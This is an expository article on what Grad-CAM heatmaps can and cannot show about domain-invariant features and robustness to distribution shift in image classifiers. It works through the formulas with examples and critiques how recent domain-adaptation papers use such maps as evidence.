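# Grad-CAM maps as evidence of domain-invariant features: what they show and what they cannot establish about robustness to distribution shift

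## Image classifiers, distribution shift and domain adaptation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, horse or guitar. A training procedure adjusts the program's weights, its internal numbers, until its answers agree with the labels people have given to a large set of example pictures. The trained classifier usually does well on new pictures of the same kind but may do badly on a different kind, such as drawings when all the examples were photographs. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that tries to fix this problem. Researchers in this field often publish heatmaps, coloured overlays meant to show which parts of a picture influenced the classifier's answer. They present the change in the heatmaps after adaptation as evidence that the classifier has learned features that hold for both kinds of picture.

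The running example will be photographs and sketches of dogs from PACS, a collection that Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. PACS has 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Suppose a classifier learns from the labelled photographs (the source domain) and then has to work on the sketches (the target domain).

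### How a convolutional classifier scores a picture

The type of classifier that matters here is the convolutional neural network. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and replaces any negative total by zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write this as

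fₖ(i, j) = max(wₖ · x(i, j), 0),

where x(i, j) is the patch of image centred on position (i, j) and wₖ holds the weights of filter number k. The totals form a grid of their own, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. This grid is a feature map, or channel.

A layer's many filters each produce a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to those maps instead of to the pixels. After several layers, a single value depends on a large region of the picture, and a channel may respond to something like an ear or a patch of fur.

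The network still needs one score per class. Many networks get there by global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. A last set of weights, the classifier head, then combines the means. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, the paper that introduced the heatmaps at issue here, give the score of class c in such a network in a form equivalent to

S(c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · mₖ, with mₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j),

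where Aₖ is feature map k, Z is the number of positions in it, and wₖ(c) is the head's weight on channel k for class c. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

A toy network has two channels on a grid of four positions. One channel responds to ear-shaped outlines and the other to fur texture. On a photograph of a dog, the outline channel outputs 4, 0, 0, 0 (mean 1) and the fur channel outputs 2, 2, 2, 2 (mean 2). If the dog score weights the outline mean by 1.5 and the fur mean by 1, it is 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.5. On a pencil sketch of the same dog, the outline channel's output is unchanged but the fur channel outputs only zeros, so the score drops to 1.5. If the class guitar scores 2 on both pictures, the network classifies the photograph as a dog and the sketch as a guitar.

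Pooling also discards the position of each value. The 4 in the outline channel could be in any of the four positions without changing the mean. Global average pooling "sums out the spatial information", as Lin and colleagues put it, so any map of where the evidence lay has to use the feature maps from before pooling.

Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the scores disagree with the label. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't favour ears over fur, so if fur texture lowers the loss on the training photographs, the fur channel gets weight.

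### Distribution shift

A training set is a sample from a distribution, which fixes how often each combination of picture and label turns up. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write P(X, Y) for the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Distribution shift means that P(X, Y) in use differs from P(X, Y) in training. The usual case for trusting a trained model rests on the two being equal, since only then does a low average loss on a large training set promise a low average loss later. The main kinds of shift are these:

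- The inputs change, P(X), while the right label for any given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. This is covariate shift.
- The class frequencies change, P(Y), while the members of each class look as they did before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) has the example of an infection that becomes more or less common while its signs stay the same.
- The link between some cue and the label changes, as when dogs stood on grass in the training photographs and lie on sofas in the new ones. *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2022) lists "correlation shift" among the names for this.

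The terms are not settled, and a real change of domain usually mixes several kinds of shift. Going from dog photographs to dog sketches is mainly a change of inputs. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) illustrates this kind of shift with almost the same pair in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and expects a model trained on the photographs to fail on the drawings. A sketched dog is still a dog, so the correct labelling rule has not changed. The model can still fail because training checks its own rule only on photographs, and many rules that agree on photographs disagree on sketches.

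### Shortcuts

Some of those rules are shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. They trained a small fully connected network (one without sliding filters) to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. A rule based on shape would also have worked on the original arrangement, as would one based on counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Accuracy on images from the training distribution therefore cannot show which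 of the three rules a network has learned.

The best-known test case with natural images is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that uses only the background would be right on 95% of the training set but wrong on every waterbird on land.

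For this reason Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. In their 2019 experiments, a ResNet-50 reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. They weighted the groups in the average by their share of the training set, so the background-only rule would score 95%. Their remedy, group DRO, trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Together with early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. Group DRO needs at least a few training images that contradict the shortcut. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a harder version of the benchmark with no such images, where every waterbird in training is on water and every landbird is on land.

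Water lies beside the bird, so a heatmap could in principle show whether the classifier relied on it, but other shortcuts occupy the same pixels as the object. Geirhos and colleagues put an elephant's skin texture on a picture of a cat, and standard networks of the time classified the image as an elephant. Fur in the toy network above is also this kind of shortcut. It is exactly where the dog is and works on photographs, but it is missing from the sketches.

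### Adaptation and generalisation

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation both prepare a classifier for a new domain, but they differ in what data they may use in training. Domain adaptation uses data from the target domain, usually without labels. If the target domain is sketches, for example, an engineer might train on labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches. Domain generalisation would instead train on several source domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and use no sketches before the test. Li and colleagues argue that generalisation is both harder and more valuable, because a large target set may not exist for some domains, such as sketches, which are far less common than photographs.

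A domain-adapted model has already been exposed to the target domain during training. If that domain is sketches, high accuracy on them shows that the procedure made good use of the sketches it had, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on woodcuts. The same applies to a heatmap drawn on a sketch. *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025), which covers machinery and structures, makes a related point that domain generalisation suits the evaluation of robustness in unseen conditions because the target data are unavailable during training. A paper that adapts a model to one domain therefore can't support a claim of robustness to distribution shift in general unless it also tests the model on a domain that played no part in training.

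### Adversarial feature alignment

One influential way to use unlabelled sketches is to make a network's features look alike across domains, in the hope that a head trained on photographs will then work on sketches too. The approach starts from the observation that an image's domain can often be identified from its features. When Li and colleagues plotted features from a pretrained network for the PACS images, the four styles separated far more clearly than the domains of an older benchmark made only of photographs.

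*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) describes a training method for domain adaptation. The network has a feature extractor, which converts a picture into a list of numbers (the features), and a label predictor, which is the classifier head. A second head, the domain classifier, receives the same features and predicts whether the picture came from the source or the target domain. The domain classifier is used only during training, and only the extractor and the label predictor are used afterward.

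Applied to the dogs, a training step runs as follows. Half of the batch consists of labelled photographs and half of unlabelled sketches, and the extractor computes features for all of them. The label predictor classifies the photographs, which yields a label loss L_y; the sketches have no labels and contribute nothing to it. The domain classifier guesses the origin of every picture, which yields a domain loss L_d, and this needs no class labels because the engineer knows which pile each picture came from. The label predictor's weights then move so as to lower L_y, and the domain classifier's weights so as to lower L_d. The extractor's weights move so as to lower

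L_y − λ L_d,

where λ is a positive number that sets the balance. The minus sign is the whole trick. The extractor changes in whatever way keeps the classes apart while making the domain classifier's errors larger, and the domain classifier meanwhile keeps improving on the new features. Hence the name adversarial.

Ganin and Lempitsky reverse the sign of the domain loss's gradient with a gradient reversal layer, placed between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Suppose that for one weight in the extractor the gradient of the label loss is 0.3, the gradient of the domain loss is −0.5, and λ = 1. Without the reversal, the two gradients would sum to −0.2, and training would raise the weight slightly. With the reversal, the sum is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the weight goes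 down. In their experiments, they raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is noisy early in training.

If training succeeds, even a good domain classifier ends up close to guessing, and the features have the same or nearly the same distribution in both domains. Ganin and Lempitsky call such features domain-invariant. In the toy network, we would expect the fur channel to lose its influence, since it readily distinguishes photographs from the other domain, and the outline channel to survive. But the domain loss doesn't specify this outcome, since it contains nothing about ears or dogs.

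The results were good for their time but uneven. In one test, the method adapted a network from MNIST, a set of plain handwritten digits, to similar digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Accuracy on the blended digits rose from 57.5% without adaptation to 81.5% with it, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled target images. The method failed to adapt from MNIST to photographed house numbers, and Ganin and Lempitsky knew of no unsupervised method that could.

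Many recent papers address source-free adaptation, in which the engineer has a model trained on the source domain and unlabelled target pictures, but cannot access the source pictures because of privacy or data transmission limits. The source and target features therefore cannot be aligned directly. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Assistant Domains Transformer for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, roughly divide existing methods into those that generate synthetic pictures or features as a substitute and those that train on the model's own predictions of the target labels.

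### Heatmaps as evidence

A Grad-CAM map is a coarse heatmap for one picture and one class. It adds up a layer's feature maps, using weights taken from the gradients of the class score. Authors print these maps so that readers can judge whether the classifier relied on sensible parts of the picture. In *CAMO*, for example, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present a model that uses text and images to classify social media posts about disasters, including types of disaster absent from its training data. The model uses a gradient reversal layer of the kind just described. In identifying informative posts, it averaged 90.3% accuracy on the unseen disaster types, against 86.1% for a rival model called CLMC. In side-by-side Grad-CAM maps, CLMC's often highlight the background and CAMO's the regions that show the disaster. Ma and colleagues offer this as "additional evidence" that CAMO captures domain-invariant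 features.

If a classifier's Grad-CAM map shifts from the water to the bird, the classifier seems to have stopped using the background as a shortcut. But a map that covers a dog is consistent with a classifier that uses the fur or one that uses the ears. A changed map therefore leaves open which features the classifier uses and how well it will perform on images from another domain.

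## How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM takes a trained network, an image and a class as inputs. The class can differ from the network's prediction. For a photograph of a dog, an engineer can compute maps for dog, sheep and guitar, and the three maps will usually differ. Computing a map requires one forward pass, which produces the feature maps and class scores, and part of a backward pass, which produces gradients, and it leaves the network unchanged.

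### The two formulas

Selvaraju and colleagues take the feature maps Aₖ of one convolutional layer, normally the last, and the score S(c) of the chosen class c. Their first formula gives each channel a weight:

αₖ(c) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j).

The second combines the channels into a map:

L(i, j) = max(Σₖ αₖ(c) · Aₖ(i, j), 0).

The term ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the score with respect to a single value in a single feature map. It measures how fast the score would rise if channel k were slightly more active at position (i, j), with the network's weights held fixed. Backpropagation computes this gradient for every channel and position in a single pass. Training instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

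S(c) is the raw score, before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of dog can rise just because the guitar score fell, so a gradient taken after the softmax would mix evidence about the two classes.

Averaging the gradient over the Z positions gives one weight per channel. Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a "partial linearization" of the network after the chosen layer, meaning that the method treats everything after that layer as a weighted sum of channels. This is exact for some networks, but in others the gradient varies by position and averaging it introduces errors. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids these errors by not averaging the gradient.

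The second formula multiplies each channel's value at a position by the channel's weight and adds up the products. A position gets a high value if channels with large weights are active there. The formula then replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted to keep only features that raise the score, and they expected the negative positions to belong to other classes.

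They also tested the ReLU by drawing a box around the highlighted region and comparing it with the object's true box. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that discarding negative values helps the map fall on the object, but no evidence that those values were unimportant to the score.

Later convolutional layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow them in some networks discard information about position. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expected the last convolutional layer to give the best maps, and in their examples the maps located the object progressively less well at earlier layers.

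The result is a small grid of numbers, and two more steps turn it into the printed heatmap. Software first enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, usually by bilinear interpolation, in which each pixel receives an average of the nearest four cells, weighted by closeness. It also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, give the usual formula as

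(L − min L) / (max L − min L).

A colour scale, often from blue for 0 to red for 1, then turns the rescaled map into an overlay. Rescaling removes the overall magnitude of the map's values, so readers comparing two maps cannot see whether the values in one are ten times as large as those in the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, followed by global average pooling and a linear head. The picture shows a dog at the top left and grass at the bottom right. Channel 1 responds to the dog and channel 2 to the grass, and the head's weights for the class "dog" are 1 and 0.5. The grass channel may have a positive weight because most dogs in the training photographs stood on grass.

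Each channel has a single 4 and three zeros, so each mean is 1, and the dog score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Raising any one of the four values in channel 1 by a small amount raises the mean by a quarter of that amount. The score rises equally, because the head's weight is 1. The gradient is therefore 0.25 at all four positions, including the three where the channel's activation is zero, and its average is also 0.25. For channel 2, where the head's weight is 0.5, the average is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

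| Position | Channel 1 (dog) | Channel 2 (grass) | Map: 0.25 × channel 1 + 0.125 × channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

The map's values add up to 1.5, which is the score. This is no accident. With αₖ(c) = wₖ(c)/Z, the sum over all positions is

Σᵢⱼ Σₖ (wₖ(c)/Z) · Aₖ(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · mₖ = S(c).

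For this network, the map therefore divides the score exactly among positions, with two thirds of the dog score coming from the dog and one third from the grass. The enlarged overlay is less exact. A pixel halfway between the centres of the two upper cells gets the value 0.5, the same as the grass, although neither channel is active at the top right.

The division also depends on the head. Many networks have further layers between the pooled means and the score. A minimal case is a single hidden unit that subtracts a constant and replaces a negative result by zero:

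S = max(m₁ + 0.5 m₂ − 1, 0).

The score is now 0.5. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how fast the score rises, so the gradients and the map are the same as before, and the map's total of 1.5 is three times the score. If the constant is 2 instead of 1, the unit outputs zero and stays at zero after any small change in the channels. All the gradients are then zero and the map is blank, even though the dog and the grass are both in the picture and both channels respond. With heads like these, a cell's value is still an activation multiplied by a sensitivity, but it isn't a share of the score.

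### The older class activation map

Grad-CAM generalises a method from the year before. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks in which global pooling feeds straight into a linear head. Such a head already contains one weight per channel and class, so no gradient is necessary. Their class activation map, or CAM, is

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · Aₖ(i, j).

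To see how the two are related, start from the score of such a network, S(c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j). Its gradient with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ(c)/Z, whatever the position. The average of Z equal numbers is that same number, so αₖ(c) = wₖ(c)/Z, and the Grad-CAM map is

L(i, j) = max(M(i, j)/Z, 0).

The Grad-CAM map is thus the class activation map divided by the number of positions, with negative values removed. In the example, the class activation map is 4 on the dog and 2 on the grass, while the Grad-CAM map is 1.0 on the dog and 0.5 on the grass. Rescaling turns both maps into 1 and 0.5, so the overlays are identical.

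The main text of the Grad-CAM paper states that αₖ(c) equals wₖ(c). Only the appendix mentions the factor 1/Z, which comes from mean pooling and disappears when the map is rescaled. Zhou and colleagues use sum pooling and set the head's bias term to zero, so their map sums to the class score without division.

Using gradients lets Grad-CAM work on almost any network. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps, so it has no single head weight per channel. To draw a class activation map, an engineer must replace those layers with pooling and a linear head and then retrain. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, this raised VGG-16's classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM requires no such changes. ResNet-50, a common choice in domain adaptation, already ends in pooling and a linear head. Unless the adaptation method inserts more nonlinear layers, a Grad-CAM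 map of its last feature maps is a class activation map without the negative values.

Later methods mostly keep the weighted sum but change how the weights are computed. Score-CAM, for instance, masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that channel's weight. Ablation-CAM removes a channel and measures the effect. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods.

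### What the map leaves out

The most basic thing a Grad-CAM map leaves out is the network's prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave the class airliner a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for boxer (the breed of dog) and tiger cat still highlighted the right animals. They reasonably took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such tampering, but it also means that a network can produce a well-placed dog map while classifying the picture as an airliner. A map of a sketch is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports what the network predicted.

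Because Grad-CAM sums over the channels k, the map does not show how much each channel contributed. In the previous section's network, the outline channel had values 4, 0, 0, 0 and a head weight of 1.5, and the fur channel had values 2, 2, 2, 2 and a head weight of 1. The Grad-CAM channel weights are therefore 0.375 and 0.25, and the map is 2.0 in the first cell and 0.5 in the other three. A network with a single channel, values 8, 2, 2, 2 and a head weight of 1 has exactly the same map. Someone with access to the first network could plot its two weighted channels separately, but published figures normally show only the total.

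Negative evidence also disappears from the map, either because the ReLU removes it or because positive evidence in the same cell outweighs it. Suppose the network in the worked example has a third channel that responds to wool, with a value of 4 at the bottom left and a head weight of −0.5. The dog score falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The ReLU replaces the bottom-left cell's total of −0.5 with zero, so the map is unchanged and no longer adds up to the score. If the wool response is at the top left instead, it cancels half of the dog's contribution, and the dog and the grass both end up at 0.5. Selvaraju and colleagues partly remedy this by reversing the sign of the gradients to draw a second map of the regions that count against the class. That map would show only the wool if it were at the bottom left, but would be blank if the wool were at the top left, because that cell's total still favours dog.

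Grad-CAM maps lack fine detail because they are computed from low-resolution feature maps. ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so its last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells, each corresponding to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The smooth contours of the printed heatmap come from interpolation between these cells.

VGG-16's maps are finer, at 14 × 14, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that even these missed the thin frames of bicycles. Zhou and colleagues attributed the poor localisation of another network, GoogLeNet, to its 7 × 7 grid. When they removed some of its layers to get a 14 × 14 grid, its localisation error (counting a hit in any of five guesses as correct) fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, although it classified images slightly less accurately. They also added a new layer, so the finer grid may not be the only cause of the improvement.

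The coarse grid is a serious limit for sketches. A pencil stroke may be a few pixels wide, and a cell of 32 × 32 pixels can't separate the stroke from the blank paper beside it.

The blocks also give too narrow an idea of what each cell depends on. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces a given feature. To calculate it, one starts from a single value in the last layer, with r = 1, and works back to the picture. A layer whose filter is k positions wide and moves s positions at a time turns a field of r into one of

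s · r + (k − s).

If two layers have filters three positions wide, and the first moves two positions at a time and the second moves one, the field grows from 1 to 3 and then to 2 × 3 + (3 − 2) = 7 pixels. The accompanying code library, *receptive field*, lists a field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50. That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel picture, and by the library's figures even a corner cell's field covers the entire picture.

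*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper, shows that the influence of these pixels follows a bell curve around the field's centre, and that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. A cell therefore mostly reflects what is near it, which justifies laying the grid over the picture. But the region that influences a cell is still wider than the block that the overlay colours. In a picture from Waterbirds, part of the value of a red cell on the bird may come from the water around it, and the map does not show how much.

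### Why "attention map" is the wrong name

Authors often describe these heatmaps in terms of attention. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that the model "attends to the object region" in a picture of a fish and that its attention "drifts" to the ocean in a picture of a speedboat. This is harmless as shorthand, but taken literally it suggests that the network selected a region and ignored the rest. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, and Grad-CAM computes the map afterwards from the score of whichever class the engineer picked. A blue area may have had strong activations whose weighted contributions cancelled out or were negative.

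The name also invites confusion with a different quantity. A vision transformer is a type of network that cuts the picture into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In the standard design there is one additional token that belongs to no patch, the classification token, and the classifier head reads only this token after the last layer. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others through a step that is actually called attention. The layer computes a table of weights,

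softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where Q and K are two sets of numbers derived from the tokens and d is their length. Each row of the table belongs to one token. Its entries are never negative and add up to one, and they fix how much the token takes from every other token. A layer has several such tables side by side, known as attention heads.

The classification token's row of attention weights, arranged as a grid and laid over the picture, looks much like a Grad-CAM map, but Eshghi and colleagues summarise its limits as "Attention alone is not explanation". The weights come from the forward pass alone and involve no class score, so they are the same for dog and for guitar. They also do not measure how much each patch contributes to a score. Suppose the classification token gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch of sky whose content adds nothing to the dog score, and 0.1 to an ear whose content would add 10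 at full weight. The sky contributes 0 and the ear 1, yet the sky is nine times as bright in the picture. Each layer adds the attention output to the existing token, so information also reaches the classification head by paths that bypass the attention weights.

Some papers nevertheless use attention weights to support the same conclusion as Grad-CAM maps. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift*, train a vision transformer to group pictures from familiar and unfamiliar domains, including bird photographs with added noise, blur or fog. For each of the 12 attention heads in the final layer, they colour red the 10% of patches with the highest classification-token weights. The red patches lie mostly on the birds, and Feng and Ge cite this as further support for "robust and domain-invariant representations". Their figure serves the same purpose as the Grad-CAM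 maps in *CAMO*, the disaster-post paper described earlier, but an objection to one kind of map may not apply to the other. For example, the 10% rule colours the same number of patches in every picture, however evenly the weights are spread.

### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

It is possible to apply Grad-CAM itself to a vision transformer, but the two formulas no longer settle what to compute. They call for feature maps, which are grids with one channel per filter, and a transformer has lists of tokens instead. Wall and colleagues work through the decisions that an engineer has to make:

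- Which layer to use, and which quantity within it. Candidates include the tokens at several stages of the layer and the attention weights themselves.
- Which number to differentiate, such as a class score before or after the softmax, or, in a model that also handles text, a measure of how well picture and text match.
- Whether to average the gradients over all the patch tokens or to take only the gradient at the classification token.
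- Whether to combine the attention heads before or after removing negative values, if the chosen quantity has separate heads.
- How to get back to a picture, which involves dropping the classification token and arranging the patch tokens in their original rows and columns.

In a vision transformer whose head uses only the classification token, Grad-CAM produces a blank map when applied to the patch tokens after the last layer. These tokens seem to be the natural counterpart of a convolutional network's last feature maps, but changing them at that point has no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero.

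Wall and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for one photograph of a terrier, which a standard model, ViT-B/16, had classified correctly. Their options for computing a map gave well over 100 plausible versions. Some highlighted the dog, while others highlighted the surroundings or looked almost inverted relative to the dog. One photograph can't show how often the choice of options matters this much, but it does show that "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" doesn't identify a particular map. An author could try several versions and print the most convincing one, perhaps without intending to mislead.

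In the same work, Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, drawn from major computer vision and machine learning venues and one open-access journal. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Those 26 papers used 13 different adaptations, several of which multiply the attention weights directly by gradients, so even the distinction between Grad-CAM and attention is blurred in practice. A reader who finds "Grad-CAM" under a transformer's heatmap often has to check the paper's code to learn what the heatmap shows.

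## The argument from heatmaps to domain-invariant features

Papers on domain adaptation usually report a method's accuracies in a table and then add pictures. A typical figure shows a row of photographs from the target domain, with heatmaps below each one for the source-only model (the model before adaptation), some rival methods and the proposed method. A sentence or two in the text explains what to notice. In examples from 2025 and 2026, authors draw strong conclusions from such figures but disagree about what a good map looks like.

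### Maps before and after adaptation

The reasoning is most explicit for CAMO, the disaster-post model described earlier. Ma and colleagues assume that two kinds of hidden features shape each post. Causal features, X_c, determine the label and are independent of the type of disaster, while spurious features, X_s, such as the background of a picture, vary with it. A classifier that uses only X_c can therefore apply the same rule, P(y | X_c), to a new type of disaster. After reporting CAMO's accuracy, they use heatmaps to investigate why it generalises, and they offer the comparison with the rival model CLMC as evidence that CAMO "captures domain-invariant features".

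Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. When earthquakes were the unseen type of disaster, CLMC, the model with the supposedly worse maps, correctly judged whether a post was informative 88.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for CAMO. CAMO's advantage came mostly from wildfires, where it scored 89.7% against CLMC's 78.1%. When Ma and colleagues removed CAMO's components one at a time, accuracy depended most on the shared representation of text and images and a technique that blends training examples within it, and less on the adversarial training that is supposed to make the features invariant. The heatmaps also cover only the pictures, although both models use the text of each post as well.

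CLMC is a different model, not CAMO before adaptation. Three other papers, all in the source-free setting, compare maps from before and after adaptation. The first, by Shao and colleagues, is about CADTrans, a vision transformer. They report that the source-only model's map for a picture of a calculator covers only the background, while CADTrans's map covers most of the calculator. They write that this "proves" that adaptation improved the model's attention.

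Three of the same researchers make a similar comparison for a convolutional network called ARFNet. Shao, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, report that the source-only model's map covers very little of an alarm clock and ARFNet's covers much more. Both papers state that the source-only model "can hardly pay attention to the main regions".

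The third method, DPTM, splits the target images by how confident the model is. It trains on the model's own labels for the confident cases. For the rest, it uses an image generator to turn each one into an example of a newly assigned class while preserving the look of the target domain. In *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that DPTM's maps consistently fall on the object, whereas the source-only model's tend to fall on the background or cover the entire image.

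The accuracies below are averages over all the pairs of source and target domains in each dataset.

| Method | Dataset | Fault in the source-only map | Source-only accuracy | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADTrans | Office-31 | Covers only the background | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| ARFNet | DomainNet-126 | Covers too little of the object | 58.1% | 70.3% |
| DPTM | Office-Home | Covers the background or the entire image | 62.2% | 91.2% |

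The first row is puzzling because the source-only model was right 86.2% of the time, although its maps supposedly miss the main regions. Office-31 has 31 classes of office objects, so guessing would be right only about 3% of the time. Backgrounds are unlikely to explain the model's accuracy. One of the three domains consists of Amazon product pictures, often on plain white, and a model trained on those can hardly have learned to recognise a calculator by what is behind it. Either the printed maps are not typical of the source-only model, which is possible because authors choose which pictures to print, or the maps do not show what the model used.

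The problem with the second row is that the models differ in architecture as well as adaptation. The source-only model is an ordinary ResNet-50, while ARFNet adds attention modules to each block. Shao, Zhang and Wang attribute the ResNet's poor map to its weak ability to focus on the object, an explanation based on architecture rather than adaptation. Without adaptation, the two architectures are almost equally accurate on DomainNet-126, at 58.1% and 58.6%. A map from ARFNet before adaptation would help separate the effects of architecture and adaptation.

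Some authors show Grad-CAM maps only from after adaptation. In *Source-free Semantic Regularization Learning for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation*, for example, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapt a model with a few labelled target images. They observe from the maps that the model captures the key information against both simple and complex backgrounds, and they credit their training method, SERL. But the source-only model might have produced similar maps.

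All these papers also include a t-SNE plot, which reduces each picture's features to a point in two dimensions and usually places pictures with similar features close together. These plots are in one way better evidence of invariance than heatmaps, because they cover many pictures at once and can show whether the two domains overlap. But neat plots and good performance don't always occur together.

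In *TCSA-UDA*, Maurya, Liu and Zwiggelaar (2025) adapt a model that outlines organs in medical scans from MRI to CT. When they added a loss that aligns the average features of each class across the two domains, the overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 74.7% to 77.1%, but the silhouette score, which measures how well the classes separate in the feature plot, fell from 0.16 to 0.10. With a further loss based on text descriptions of the organs, both measures improved, to 82.4% and 0.34. They also show how the Grad-CAM maps change as they add losses. This is more informative than a comparison with a rival model, because fewer things change at each step.

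### What counts as a good map

CADTrans and ARFNet are supposed to be better because their maps cover more of the object. Shao and colleagues concede that two rival methods' maps also highlight the right objects, but criticize these maps as "not comprehensive enough".

*Closing the Confusion Loop* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the opposite standard. Its method, CGA, adapts a model from computer-generated pictures to real photographs and focuses on classes the model tends to confuse. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, with descriptions such as "a truck that looks like a bus". For a photograph of a bus, the map from the source-only model highlights the front, and the map from a rival method, CoWA, highlights the overall structure. CGA without these descriptions produces an even broader map, while the full method produces one concentrated on the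 doors. Wang and colleagues consider the doors "more discriminative" and conclude that CGA is good at telling similar classes apart.

Each standard makes sense for its example. Buses and trucks have similar outlines, so a door may be the best way to distinguish them, whereas a calculator's overall shape may set it apart from other office equipment. But if both standards are available, authors can present a map as an improvement whether it widens across the object or narrows. By the standard Shao and colleagues use for the calculator, CoWA's map of the bus would be better than CGA's.

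A numerical measure would not settle the matter, because different measures can score the same map differently. Suppose a bus fills 10 of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 map. One map has equal positive values in all 10 cells and zeros elsewhere, and another has positive values only in the 2 cells with the doors. Both maps score 100% if the measure is the share of the map's total that falls on the bus, but if it is the share of the bus that the map covers, the first scores 100% and the second 20%. Neither measure indicates whether the features in those cells would look the same in another domain.

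CGA did classify more trucks correctly than CoWA, 74.5% compared with 53.8%. However, the version of CGA with the broader map averaged 91.4% across all classes and the full method averaged 92.2%, so the visible narrowing of the map accompanied a gain of only 0.8 percentage points.

### Maps that describe a known failure

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, by Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), uses Grad-CAM more modestly. They trained five detectors to tell human artwork from images made by older image generators, then tested them on 10,000 images from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The detectors did well on images from the generators they were trained on but mistook many of the new images for human work. Grad-CAM maps for these mistakes were weaker and more diffuse. The paper describes its study of the failures as "qualitative" and bases its claim that the detectors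 are not robust on the measured errors.

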